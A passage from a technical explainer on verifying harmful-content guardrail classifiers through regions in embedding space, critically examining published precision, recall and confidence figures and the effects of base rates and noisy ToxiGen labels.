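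A full covariance matrix records how every pair of coordinates varies together, so the clouds can slant in any direction. It has d(d + 1)/2 numbers to estimate for each component, or about 8.4 million when d is 4,096, and estimating them reliably takes far more examples than there are dimensions. A diagonal matrix keeps only the d variances, so it is easier to fit, but its clouds must line up with the coordinate axes. Kezins and colleagues find that full covariance gives higher precision and diagonal covariance higher recall, much like a tight rotated box compared with a loose upright one.

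The mixture also yields a different kind of certificate. If x follows one of the bell-shaped clouds, then the weighted sum z follows an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve with mean w · μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is

P = Σ π_c [1 − Φ((t − w · μ_c − b) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))]

where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the threshold on the z scale and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

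For example, let τ be 0.7, so t is 0.85. Suppose 70% of the mixture belongs to a component whose z has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and 30% to one with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. The classifier flags 98.4% of the first and 74.3% of the second, so P is about 91%.

This figure is a probability under the fitted model, so it is not a guarantee about any particular prompt. Bell curves extend for ever in both directions, so P can approach 100% but never reach it. The formula also covers the whole mixture, including the thin outer parts that the density cut-off excludes. Precision and recall measured with the cut-off therefore apply to a somewhat different object from the one in the certificate.

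The choice of covariance also affects P. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both weights are 1, the true variance of z is 3.8, but a diagonal covariance matrix gives 2. If the weights are 1 and −1, the true variance is 0.2, but the diagonal matrix still gives 2. Ignoring correlations can therefore make P too high or too low.

### Small cubes against rewordings

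Casadio and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) show experimentally how much the choice of region matters. They measure "verifiability", the share of regions that the verifier can prove, and "generalisability", the share of newly generated rewordings that fall inside at least one region.

Their baseline is a small cube around each positive sentence, with the same half-width ε on every axis. They compare cubes of two sizes with boxes drawn around a sentence and its rewordings, and with a single box around all the positive sentences, shrunk to exclude every negative example. The rewordings of the robot questions change individual words, while those of the medical queries come from Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce altered versions of a sentence.

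| Dataset | Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot questions | One shrunk box | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
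| Medical queries | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Boxes around rewordings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical queries | One shrunk box | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

ERAN proved nearly 98% of the smallest cubes on the medical queries, but together those cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings, so reporting the proof rate alone would be misleading. Casadio and colleagues call such results mathematically sound but useless in practice. Clustering the positive class into 50 to 250 boxes didn't solve the problem, because ERAN never proved more than 6% of those boxes, even for classifiers trained to make proofs easier.

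Boxes around rewordings do better than cubes of roughly similar size. On the robot questions, the boxes contain more of the new sentences, and Marabou verifies over six times as many boxes as cubes. On the medical queries, boxes and cubes contain about the same share of new sentences, but Marabou verifies 62% of the boxes and 38% of the cubes. The rewordings show which coordinates change when the meaning stays the same, so a box can be wide on those axes and narrow on the others, while a cube has the same width on every axis.

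Volume is a confusing measure of size in 30 dimensions. The single shrunk box for the robot questions has about 6 × 10¹⁹ times the volume of an average box around rewordings, but it is only about 4.6 times as wide on each axis.

Casadio and colleagues present the 47.67% as the share of new sentences inside verified boxes, but it counts sentences in all the boxes, and Marabou verified fewer than one in eight of those boxes. The new sentences are also machine-generated variations on the same originals, many of them produced by the same word changes that shaped the boxes. This overlap favours the boxes over the cubes, and it means the figure is weak evidence of how well the boxes would cover questions that people phrase independently.

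Adversarial training raised the share of medical boxes that Marabou could verify from 62% to 82%. In this method, the developer searches each region for the point that the classifier handles worst and trains the classifier on that point. Simply adding the rewordings to the training data lowered the share to 50% or less.

Adversarial training changes the classifier but not the regions, so the regions' recall stays the same. In a later experiment on the robot questions, it raised the share of regions that were proved from 2.6% to 15.9% and the classifier's own recall from 91% to 99%. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged questions that really were positive, fell from 96% to 85%. Some of the extra proofs may therefore have come from the classifier flagging more questions of every kind.

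### Wrong sentences inside proved regions

Generalisability is the same as region recall, provided the sentences counted are a fair sample of the class. "Embedding error" corresponds less exactly to precision. Casadio and colleagues define it as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class.

This measure counts regions, not sentences. A region with one wrong sentence counts the same as a region with a hundred wrong sentences, regardless of how many correct sentences each contains. With a single region, the embedding error can only be 0% or 100%.

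For this test they built the boxes from a mixture of typing errors, word changes and paraphrases by Vicuna, an open chatbot, and counted sentences only in the regions that Marabou had verified. Embedding error was zero for the medical queries and at most 3 regions in 3,400 (0.09%) for the robot questions. One of the wrong sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of the harmless question "Are you a chump?"

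They also report how many wrong-class sentences fell inside, which makes it possible to calculate precision. In the worst case for the robot questions, the proved regions contained 9,530 of 44,013 positive rewordings and 101 of 40,270 negative ones. Region recall was 21.7%, and region precision was 9,530 out of 9,631, or 99.0%. For the medical queries the best figures were 70.6% and 100%. (Readers who consult the paper should know that one of its footnotes swaps the definitions of precision and recall.)

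These precision figures are probably too high, because they treat every rewording as keeping its original label. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check a sample. For Vicuna's paraphrases of the robot questions, one judged 20% of the labels to be wrong and the other 24%, although they often disagreed about which ones. A paraphrase that is no longer harmful still counts as correct if it falls inside the region, and the box may have been enlarged to include it. Removing rewordings whose vectors pointed in a clearly different direction from the original's made the boxes smaller and raised the share of proofs from 15.9% to 21.9%, but this filter relies on the same encoder that may have misplaced the sentence.

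The recall figures may also be a poor guide to how many new medical queries the boxes would catch, because the rewordings used to test the boxes may be the same ones used to draw them. Casadio and colleagues use the same notation for both sets, and in this experiment the share of rewordings inside proved boxes closely follows the share of boxes proved (70.1% and 70.6% in one medical case, 58.8% and 58.7% in another). One would expect this if the sets were the same, since every box contains the sentences used to draw it. Recall would then mostly reflect how many boxes Marabou could prove.

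## Measuring the precision and recall of a region

To measure recall fairly, the researcher has to set aside some labelled harmful texts before building the region, so that they don't influence its shape. Kezins and colleagues use 10,000 harmful and 100 benign records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech. They build each region from 9,900 of the harmful records, then test it on the remaining 100 and the 100 benign ones.

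A researcher who tries several settings, such as different minimum cluster sizes, also needs a third set of examples for choosing among them. Otherwise, part of the winning setting's score may be due to luck. Jin and colleagues split their data in the ratio 6:1:3 for building, tuning and final measurement. Kezins and colleagues choose the cluster size that gives the best-scoring region, but they describe no separate tuning set.

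### From held-out prompts to four counts

The researcher runs each held-out text through the same network and reads the vector at the same place as before. For a rotated box, the researcher then converts each vector x to x̃ = Vᵀx, where V is the matrix computed from the construction set. Running SVD again on the held-out texts would produce different axes, and the box's limits would not apply to them.

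A text is inside the box if lᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ uᵢ on every axis. With several boxes, each can have its own rotation, and a text is inside the region if at least one box contains it. For a Gaussian mixture, a text is inside the region if the density at x is above the cut-off.

The example here is the rotated box drawn earlier around prompts P, Q and R. It runs from −2.5 to 2.5 along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and from −1.5 to −1 along (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows ten invented held-out prompts, five harmful and five benign. Its last column gives z for the same head as before, with weights 1.5 and −2 and offset 0.5.

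| Prompt | Label | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates | Inside? | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | (1.0, −0.7) | (0.38, −1.16) | Yes | 3.40 |
| 2 | Harmful | (2.0, 0.1) | (1.66, −1.12) | Yes | 3.30 |
| 3 | Harmful | (−0.5, −2.0) | (−1.60, −1.30) | Yes | 3.75 |
| 4 | Harmful | (3.1, 0.9) | (3.02, −1.14) | No | 3.35 |
| 5 | Harmful | (0.2, −0.4) | (−0.08, −0.44) | No | 1.60 |
| 6 | Benign | (0.5, −1.2) | (−0.32, −1.26) | Yes | 3.65 |
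| 7 | Benign | (−1.0, 1.0) | (−0.20, 1.40) | No | −3.00 |
| 8 | Benign | (1.0, 2.0) | (2.00, 1.00) | No | −2.00 |
| 9 | Benign | (−2.0, 0.5) | (−1.30, 1.60) | No | −3.50 |
| 10 | Benign | (0.0, 1.5) | (0.90, 1.20) | No | −2.50 |

For prompt 1, the first rotated coordinate is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.7) = 0.38 and the second is −0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.7) = −1.16. Both are within the limits. A researcher who forgot to rotate would compare −0.7 with the upper limit of −1 and wrongly count the prompt as outside.

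Everything else follows from four counts.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 3 | 1 |
| Outside the region | 2 | 4 |

Region precision is 75%, because 3 of the 4 prompts inside the region (top row) are harmful. Region recall is 60%, because 3 of the 5 harmful prompts (left column) are inside. Region specificity is 80%, because 4 of the 5 benign prompts (right column) are outside.

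After measuring their regions, Kezins and colleagues rebuild them from all 10,000 harmful records and verify the new versions, so the regions they verify are not quite the ones they measured. The extra records are only 1% of the total, but any one of them can enlarge a box.

### What F1 hides

People often combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

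F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of harmful examples inside the region, b is the number of benign examples inside it, and c is the number of harmful examples outside it. The box above has an F1 of 6/9, or 67%.

A region that covers the whole space contains all ten prompts, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Its F1 is 10/15, or 67%, the same as the box's. But this region is useless because it doesn't separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and the verdict is SAT for every head with a non-zero weight. The two regions have the same F1 because the formula leaves out the benign examples outside a region. If 90% of the test examples were harmful, the region covering the whole space would have an F1 of 95%.

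F1 also gives the same score to regions with opposite faults. A region with 95% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 33%, and so does one with 20% precision and 95% recall. An UNSAT verdict on the first region guarantees little about detection, while the same verdict on the second guarantees a lot, though probably with many false alarms.

If a researcher needs one number, Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus one, is safer. Kezins and colleagues use it to choose a classifier's threshold. For a region, J is the share of harmful examples that fall inside it minus the share of benign examples that do. The box in the example has a J of 0.4. An empty region and a region that covers everything both have a J of 0.

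### The region's scores and the classifier's scores

At τ = 0.7, the classifier flags the six of these ten prompts with a z above 0.85, which are prompts 1 to 6. Its recall is 100%, compared with 60% for the region, and its precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%, compared with 75%.

Kezins and colleagues use the terms "precision" and "recall" for both the classifier and the region, though the figures can differ widely. Their classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, flagged all 100 harmful records in its test, a recall of 100%, with a precision of 97%. The single box drawn around that model's harmful representations had a recall of 23%. A reader who confused the two recall figures could wrongly conclude that the classifier missed three-quarters of hate speech, or that a proof about the box covered all hate speech.

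### Precision or specificity?

Kezins and colleagues report 89% precision for that Llama box, but they define precision as "the frequency of benign activations correctly excluded from these regions", which is specificity. With 100 harmful and 100 benign test records, the difference between the two is large.

Suppose 23 of the harmful records are inside the box. If 89% is precision, about 3 benign records are also inside, because 23 out of 26 is roughly 89%. If 89% is specificity, 89 of the 100 benign records are outside and 11 are inside.

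| Meaning of "89%" | Benign records inside | Precision | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | about 3 | about 89% | 97% | 37% |
| Specificity | 11 | 68% | 89% | 34% |

F1 is almost the same in both cases, but anyone who wants to prove something about this box needs to know which is right. A proof would imply at least 3 false alarms on these 100 benign records in one case and at least 11 in the other.

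Reading the figure as precision rather than specificity does not always make a region look better. The single box for GPT-2 has a recall of 83% and a reported precision of 56%. If the 56% is precision, the box contains about 65 benign records and has an F1 of 67%, the same as a region that contains everything. If it is specificity, the box contains only 44 benign records.

The name suggests precision, as does the fact that Kezins and colleagues also report F1, which normally combines precision with recall, but their definition suggests specificity. The arithmetic also slightly favors specificity. With exactly 23 harmful records inside the region, precision would be 88.46% with 3 benign records and 92% with 2, so no whole number of benign records gives a figure that rounds to 89%. However, rounding 88.46 to 88.5 and then to 89 would give the published number. Publishing the four counts would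 settle whether the figure is precision or specificity.

An empty region has a specificity of 100% because every benign example is outside it, but its precision is undefined because it contains no examples. If a table labels specificity as precision, a nearly empty region can look excellent. Precision also has a weakness, which is that it changes with the mix of harmful and benign texts in the test set.

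### Scoring boxes on four datasets

Jin and colleagues use another set of definitions for their computer-system specifications. An example inside a box is a true positive if its label matches the permitted output and a false positive if it doesn't. An example outside all the boxes is a false negative, whatever its label. They don't count true negatives.

For the ten prompts above, this rule would count all six prompts outside the box as misses, including the four benign ones that belong outside it. Recall would fall from 60% to 3 out of 9, or 33%. The rule suits Jin and colleagues because they want boxes for every kind of input. A guardrail region is supposed to leave benign texts out, so the recall figures from Jin and colleagues can't be compared directly with those from Kezins and colleagues.

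They test four ways of getting specifications. In the first, experts write them by hand. The second divides each axis into ten equal parts and makes a box from every grid cell that contains data. The third groups the examples with k-means and draws a box around each group. The fourth, their own method, trains a decision tree on the labels.

The four datasets range from 2 to 4,096 dimensions. The smallest is a toy problem with points on three spirals. The next is for predicting a base station's upload speed from its last four readings. The third is for classifying records of network traffic under nine labels, such as a particular attack. The largest is for identifying which beam a radio transmitter is using.

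| Dataset (dimensions) | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals (2) | Grid | 94.94% | 98.83% | 96.85% |
| Spirals (2) | Clustering | 93.88% | 87.08% | 90.36% |
| Spirals (2) | Decision tree | 99.26% | 100.00% | 99.63% |
| Upload speed (4) | Experts | 89.62% | 38.86% | 54.22% |
| Upload speed (4) | Grid | 77.60% | 99.48% | 87.19% |
| Upload speed (4) | Clustering | 69.64% | 99.85% | 82.05% |
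| Upload speed (4) | Decision tree | 71.89% | 99.97% | 83.63% |
| Network traffic (78) | Clustering | 88.98% | 98.97% | 93.71% |
| Network traffic (78) | Decision tree | 99.96% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| Radio beams (4,096) | Clustering | 38.05% | 10.65% | 16.65% |
| Radio beams (4,096) | Decision tree | 43.22% | 100.00% | 60.36% |

The experts wrote rules only for upload speed, because they couldn't handle 78 or more dimensions. A typical rule is that if the last four speeds were in bands 0, 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-band scale, the next should be in band 8. These rules had the highest precision on that dataset but covered only steadily rising, falling or stable speeds. The tree was wrong more often but covered almost everything, so its F1 was much higher. The simple grid had a higher F1 still, but it was unusable on the two larger datasets, because dividing each axis into ten parts gives 10⁷⁸ cells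 in 78 dimensions. Jin and colleagues stopped the program after six hours.

The tree's recall is perfect for a reason that has nothing to do with the data. A decision tree consists of a series of comparisons, such as whether x₁₇ is at most 0.4, and training picks comparisons that separate the labels well. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, and the comparisons along the path define a box. Every new example either satisfies a comparison or fails it, so it always reaches exactly one leaf. The boxes fill the whole space between them, and no example can be outside all of them. (The tree's recall for upload speed is just below 100%, probably because Jin and colleagues discard boxes that permit too wide a range of outputs.)

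If recall is 100% by construction, F1 depends only on precision. For the radio beams, the tree's boxes had the right label for 43% of the test signals, which gives an F1 of 60%. The clustered boxes' precision was only five points lower, but their F1 was 17% because 76% of the test signals fell outside all 3,000 clusters. The 44-point difference in F1 is therefore mainly due to the gaps between the clustered boxes, which the tree's boxes can't have.

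This dataset also accounts for most of the average improvement in F1, which Jin and colleagues report as 68% over the next best method. According to the table, F1 rises by more than 260% on the radio beams and changes by between −4% and +7% on the other three datasets.

The tree's boxes would not work for a guardrail without modification. For the radio beams, a path contains at most 70 comparisons, each on one coordinate, so each box has no limits on at least 4,026 of the 4,096 coordinates. As with a region that covers the whole space, the verdict would be SAT for any classification head with a non-zero weight on one of those coordinates. A builder could close each box at the smallest and largest values of its training examples, but new examples could then fall outside every box, so perfect recall would no longer be guaranteed. Recall could be imperfect even with the boxes left open, because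 a guardrail region would consist only of the leaves labelled harmful, and a harmful prompt could land in a benign leaf.

Jin and colleagues also give each specification a statistical guarantee of accuracy, but not of precision. They define a specification's error rate as the number of wrong examples in its box divided by the size of the whole dataset. A box that contains 1% of the data and is wrong about every example in it therefore has an accuracy of 99%. This is how 99.6% of the clustered specifications for the radio beams could meet their guaranteed accuracy on new data when their precision was 38%. The guarantee also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but the boxes come from that same data.

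### Activation patterns on images of digits

A region can be defined by which neurons are on and which are off, instead of by limits on coordinates. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) describe a class this way in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. In the networks they study, each hidden neuron outputs either zero (off) or a positive number (on). Their main example is a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images.

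To build the region for the digit 0, they run all the training images of 0 through the network and record how often each neuron is on. A threshold δ determines which neurons the region constrains. With δ = 0.99, a neuron that is on for at least 99% of the images must be on, and a neuron that is on for at most 1% must be off. The others can be in either state. A new image is inside the region if every constrained neuron is in its required state.

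Lowering δ makes the region smaller because more neurons qualify, and each one adds a condition that an image must meet. The table gives the results for the 980 test images of 0 and the 9,020 of other digits, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| δ | Images of 0 inside | Other digits inside | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
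| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 79.1% | 99.9% | 88.3% |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 38.4% | 100% | 55.5% |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 11.3% | 100% | 20.3% |

Moving from 1.00 to 0.95 removes all 20 intruders but also 591 genuine zeros. Nearly all the gain in precision comes in the first step, from 1.00 to 0.99. Shrinking the region further excludes the one remaining intruder but loses hundreds more zeros. Some intruders may be mislabeled rather than wrongly included, since Geng and colleagues found test images whose official labels look wrong to people too.

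δ = 1.00 gives the best figures, but it doesn't work for proofs. For any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that was in both regions. The network gives each input only one label, so at least one of the two regions must contain an input that the network labels wrongly. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no two regions overlap. For the digit 1, they also proved that the network labels every input in the region as 1. That region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1, or 84%, and no other test images. By comparison, small ε-balls around the training images contained none of the test images.

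A researcher who chose δ by F1 alone would therefore have picked regions that can't all pass. The loosest setting, δ = 1.00, isn't available for harder pictures. Geng and colleagues found no pattern at that setting on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### Dropping the conditions a proof doesn't need

Lowering δ adds conditions without checking whether the proof needs them. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, start from the pattern at δ = 0.99 and try to remove conditions. Their basic algorithm removes the condition on one neuron at a time, reruns the verifier, and restores the condition if the proof fails. Removing a condition can't shrink the region, so recall can't fall.

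For the digit 0, the number of required neurons fell from 751 to 480, and the share of test images inside the region rose from 71.51% to 98.78%. The results for the digits 1 and 4 were similar, with recall rising from 70% to 99% and from 75% to 97%. On a small network that classifies breast tumours, the method shrank the pattern for one of the two classes from 102 neurons to 31 and raised recall from 81.40% to 95.35%.

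For the digit 0, checking neurons one by one took 751 runs of the verifier. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons together, took 33 runs and reached a recall of 93.01%, with 532 neurons still required.

The size of the improvement on digits is somewhat uncertain. The 2022 paper used the same δ and a network of the same design, but its region for 0 contained 79% of the test images rather than 71.51%, and its region for 1 contained 84% rather than 70%. An appendix to the 2024 paper also lists identical results for several digits, which looks like a copying error. But even from the higher starting points, final figures of nearly 99% would be a large gain.

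The 2024 results don't include counts of the wrong images inside regions, so region precision is unknown. The proofs do limit how low it can be, because a proved region can't contain more wrong images than the network has false alarms for that digit.

The same idea applies to boxes and guardrails. In the ten-prompt example, the head's weight along the first rotated direction is zero, so the limits on that axis don't affect the lowest score in the box. Removing them brings prompt 4 inside, which raises recall from 60% to 80% and precision from 75% to 80%, and the verdict is still UNSAT. Real heads rarely have a weight of exactly zero, but widening the box along a direction with a small weight reduces the lowest score only slightly.

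The drawback of enlarging a region this way is that the definition of harmful now depends partly on the classifier. As the region widens, it gets closer to the set of points that the classifier already flags, including its false alarms. Held-out harmful texts still give a fair measure of recall, since they were not used to widen the region. But an UNSAT result is no longer a finding about the classifier, because the algorithm kept only the changes that preserved UNSAT.

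## How far the measured numbers can be trusted

The single box around Llama's harmful representations contained 23 of 100 held-out harmful records, a recall of 23%. Another 100 records would probably have given the same box a different recall. Wrong labels or choosing the box because it scored well can also distort the figure. Region precision also depends on the benign texts in the test and on how common harmful texts are.

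### What 100 texts can tell

A confidence interval shows how far a measured share may be from the true one. If a researcher drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n is the number of texts.

This formula works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For 23 out of 26 it gives a range from 76% to 101%, and for 0 out of 100 a range with no width. Anglin (2026) tested it on simulated data in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. With fewer than 50 texts and a high true share, the intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models with small datasets, reports that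 the intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 data points.

Both papers recommend the Wilson interval as one of the better alternatives:

(np + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 4, so the centre is roughly the share of successes after adding two successes and two failures to the data. For 23 out of 100, the centre is (23 + 1.92)/103.84, or 24.0%, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(17.71 + 0.96)/103.84, or 8.2 percentage points. The true recall could plausibly be between 16% and 32%.

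The right n differs between the two measures. For recall it is the number of harmful texts in the test, and for precision it is the number of texts inside the region. The test had 200 records, but the precision of this box rests on only 26 of them if 3 benign records were inside, or 34 if 11 were. (The published 89% fits either count, depending on whether it means precision or specificity.)

| Measure | Count | Measured | 95% Wilson interval |
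|---|---|---|---|
| Region recall | 23 of 100 | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| Region precision, 3 benign records inside | 23 of 26 | 88% | 71% to 96% |
| Share of benign records inside | 3 of 100 | 3% | 1% to 8% |
| Region precision, 11 benign records inside | 23 of 34 | 68% | 51% to 81% |
| Share of benign records inside | 11 of 100 | 11% | 6% to 19% |

Finding no benign texts inside a region doesn't prove that there are none. If 3% of all benign texts fell inside, a sample of 100 would still miss them all with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if none of n sampled benign texts fall inside, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

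A larger test set reduces the margin of error. Measuring a recall of 23% to within 5 points takes about 270 harmful texts, and halving that margin takes nearly 1,100. Precision takes more texts to measure because only texts inside the region count toward it, and most fall outside. According to Anglin, measuring a share of 90% to within 5 points takes about 145 cases. If 13% of the test texts fall inside the region (26 of 200, for example), the researcher needs about 1,100 texts to get 145 inside.

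Kezins and colleagues had enough data for a larger test set. Moving 900 of their 9,900 construction records to the test set would have narrowed the interval for a 23% recall to between 20% and 26%. Their source, ToxiGen, also has over 135,000 texts labelled benign, of which they used 100.

F1 isn't a share of one group of texts, so its interval needs a different method. Anglin recommends a modified bootstrap, in which the researcher adds one imaginary text to each of the four counts (harmful or benign, inside or outside the region), then draws thousands of random samples of the same size from this enlarged set, with repeats allowed. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting F1 scores.

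### Why a deterministic result can still need error bars

Kezins and colleagues publish no intervals. They write that the verification is exact and that they fit the Gaussian mixture once on the full construction set, so "all reported results are deterministic and no error bars are applicable."

Checking the same box against the same head always gives the same SAT or UNSAT verdict, and counting the same 100 records again would give 23 again. But the test on unseen records is meant to assess how well the regions generalise, and for that purpose the 100 records are a sample.

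*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

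Some of the differences between regions are too large to be sampling error. The single box for GPT-2 had a recall of 83%, with an interval from 74% to 89%, far above the 23% for Llama's single box. The evidence that several boxes work better than one on Llama is much weaker. Recall rose from 23% to at most 28%, a net gain of five records. Even if the new boxes gained five records and lost none, a standard test for paired results shows that a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if neither region were really better.

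A Wilson interval describes one finished region. Measuring how well the *method* works would also require rebuilding the region from different construction sets, because each set would put the limits in slightly different places. Likewise, the probability calculated from a Gaussian mixture would change if the mixture were fitted to other examples.

### Precision depends on how much traffic is harmful

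Half of the records in that test were harmful. The share is usually much smaller in ordinary traffic, which lowers region precision even if the region and the two kinds of text stay the same.

Let r be region recall, i the share of benign texts inside the region, and π the base rate, meaning the share of all texts that are harmful. Harmful texts inside the region make up rπ of the traffic and benign ones make up i(1 − π), so

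precision = rπ / (rπ + i(1 − π))

If r = 23% and i = 3%, then among 100,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful, the region contains 230 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and 2,970 of the 99,000 benign ones. Precision is then 230 out of 3,200, or about 7%.

| Harmful share of traffic | Precision if i = 3% | Precision if i = 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 68% |
| 7% | 37% | 14% |
| 1% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

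The 7% row roughly matches the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot demo. Commercial traffic may contain a far smaller share. The system that Cunningham and colleagues ran in the background on Claude traffic flagged only 0.05% of queries, though the share that were harmful may differ.

Sampling error carries over into these figures. If i could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, precision at a base rate of 1% could range from about 3% to 18%, even with recall fixed at 23%.

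To keep precision at 88% when 1% of traffic is harmful, the region could contain only about 0.03% of benign texts. Showing this would take about 10,000 benign test texts, with none of them in the region. A researcher who can't collect that many should at least publish r and i separately, so that readers can calculate precision for their own base rate. An UNSAT verdict gives a lower bound on the classifier's recall and another on its false-alarm rate. These bounds use r and i directly, so they don't change with the base rate.

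### Harmless texts that look harmful

The value of i depends on which benign texts the researcher picks. Suppose a region contains no easy benign texts, such as those about cooking or holidays, but 30% of the hard ones, which mention violence or prejudice. With 90 easy texts and 10 hard ones, i would be 3%. If recall is 23% and there are equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, precision would be 100% when all the benign texts are easy and 43% when they are all hard.

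XSTest, published in 2023, is a set of hard examples. It has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with Nvidia, tests current guardrail models on XSTest, ToxicChat and a third dataset. Some models catch more unsafe prompts than others but also block more safe ones, so Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity alongside F1.

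*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) shows how large the problem can be. It merged five toxicity datasets and had students relabel about 11,500 of the texts. Many of the harmless texts, like the toxic ones, mention an ethnic group, a religion or a gender. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the 47% share of toxic texts in the test set.

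| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on this data | 82% | 76% | about 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 72% | about 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 66% | about 41% |
| Perspective API | 77% | 48% | about 75% |

These are classifiers rather than regions, and newer models may do better. But a region built from such a classifier's vectors could have the same difficulty, because the vectors for harmless and hateful remarks about the same group may be close together.

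The benign records that Kezins and colleagues used are harder to classify than small talk, because ToxiGen's benign texts also mention minority groups. They don't include harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. A builder should measure i separately on ordinary traffic and on a hard set, because an average of the two depends on how many of each the test contains.

### Labels inherited from a prompt

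Most of the texts in *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) were labelled automatically, without anyone reading them first. The dataset has 274,186 texts written by the language model GPT-3, about half of them labelled toxic. Each prompt gave GPT-3 a few example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, and GPT-3 wrote another like them. If the examples were hateful, the new sentence was labelled toxic.

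People then rated 8,960 randomly chosen texts for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with scores above 3 counted as toxic. The raters agreed with only 57.91% of the toxic labels on texts that GPT-3 had written in the ordinary way, and with 66.86% on texts written with ALICE, a method that steers GPT-3 towards sentences a toxicity classifier will get wrong. Ordinary generation produced 95% of the dataset, so raters would agree with about 58% of all the toxic labels. They agreed with at least 90% of the benign labels.

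The abstract of *ToxiGen* reports that people considered 94.5% of the texts they had already judged toxic to be hate speech as well. This figure is easy to mistake for label accuracy, which it does not measure.

Some of the mismatch reflects real disagreement about what is toxic. All three raters agreed on 55% of the 792 texts in a separate test set. Raters can also miss things, and they labelled one text harmless although it praised a misogynist group, probably because they didn't recognise the group's name. Still, Atil and colleagues found ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" compared with those of the four other datasets they merged.

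Only about 2,800 texts in the large human check had both a toxic label and a toxic rating, assuming that half of the sample was labelled toxic. The check therefore cannot have confirmed the labels of most of the 10,000 harmful records that Kezins and colleagues use. The error rate is also harder to judge because the records contain both the prompt and GPT-3's reply. One record that they present as a missed harm has a prompt listing sexist remarks and a harmless reply about local news articles. Its correct label depends on whether the classifier is supposed to judge the whole exchange or only the reply.

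If harm is judged by the reply, perhaps 58 of the 100 held-out records labelled "harmful" really are harmful. The box contains 26 records, 23 of them labelled harmful. If it contains the same share of the correctly labelled records as of the mislabelled ones, recall would stay at 23%, but only about 13 of the 26 records would be harmful, so precision would fall from 88% to about 51%. If all 23 were really harmful, recall would be 40%.

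Wrong labels in the construction set do more damage, because the outermost examples determine the box. A box with 4,096 axes has 8,192 limits, so each of the 9,900 records sets 0.83 of them on average. If 1% of the records have wrong labels but typical vectors, those 99 records set about 82 limits. Mislabelled texts from outside the harmful area would set more.

Label errors can also decide the verdict. Suppose one in 1,000 records labelled harmful is actually benign, which would be a very low error rate for toxicity data. A box around 10,000 of these records then contains ten benign texts. If the classifier correctly leaves even one of them unflagged, the labelling error makes the verdict SAT.

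Rereading the 200 held-out records would take a person a few hours and would improve every figure calculated from them. Rereading the construction set would take longer. Checking only the records at the edge of the box would still mean rereading more than half of the 9,900, since that many would set at least one of the 8,192 limits under the same assumption of typical vectors. The checkers shouldn't see the classifier's scores, because they may then remove the examples it gets wrong, which are the ones a test is supposed to find.

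### Keeping the best of several regions

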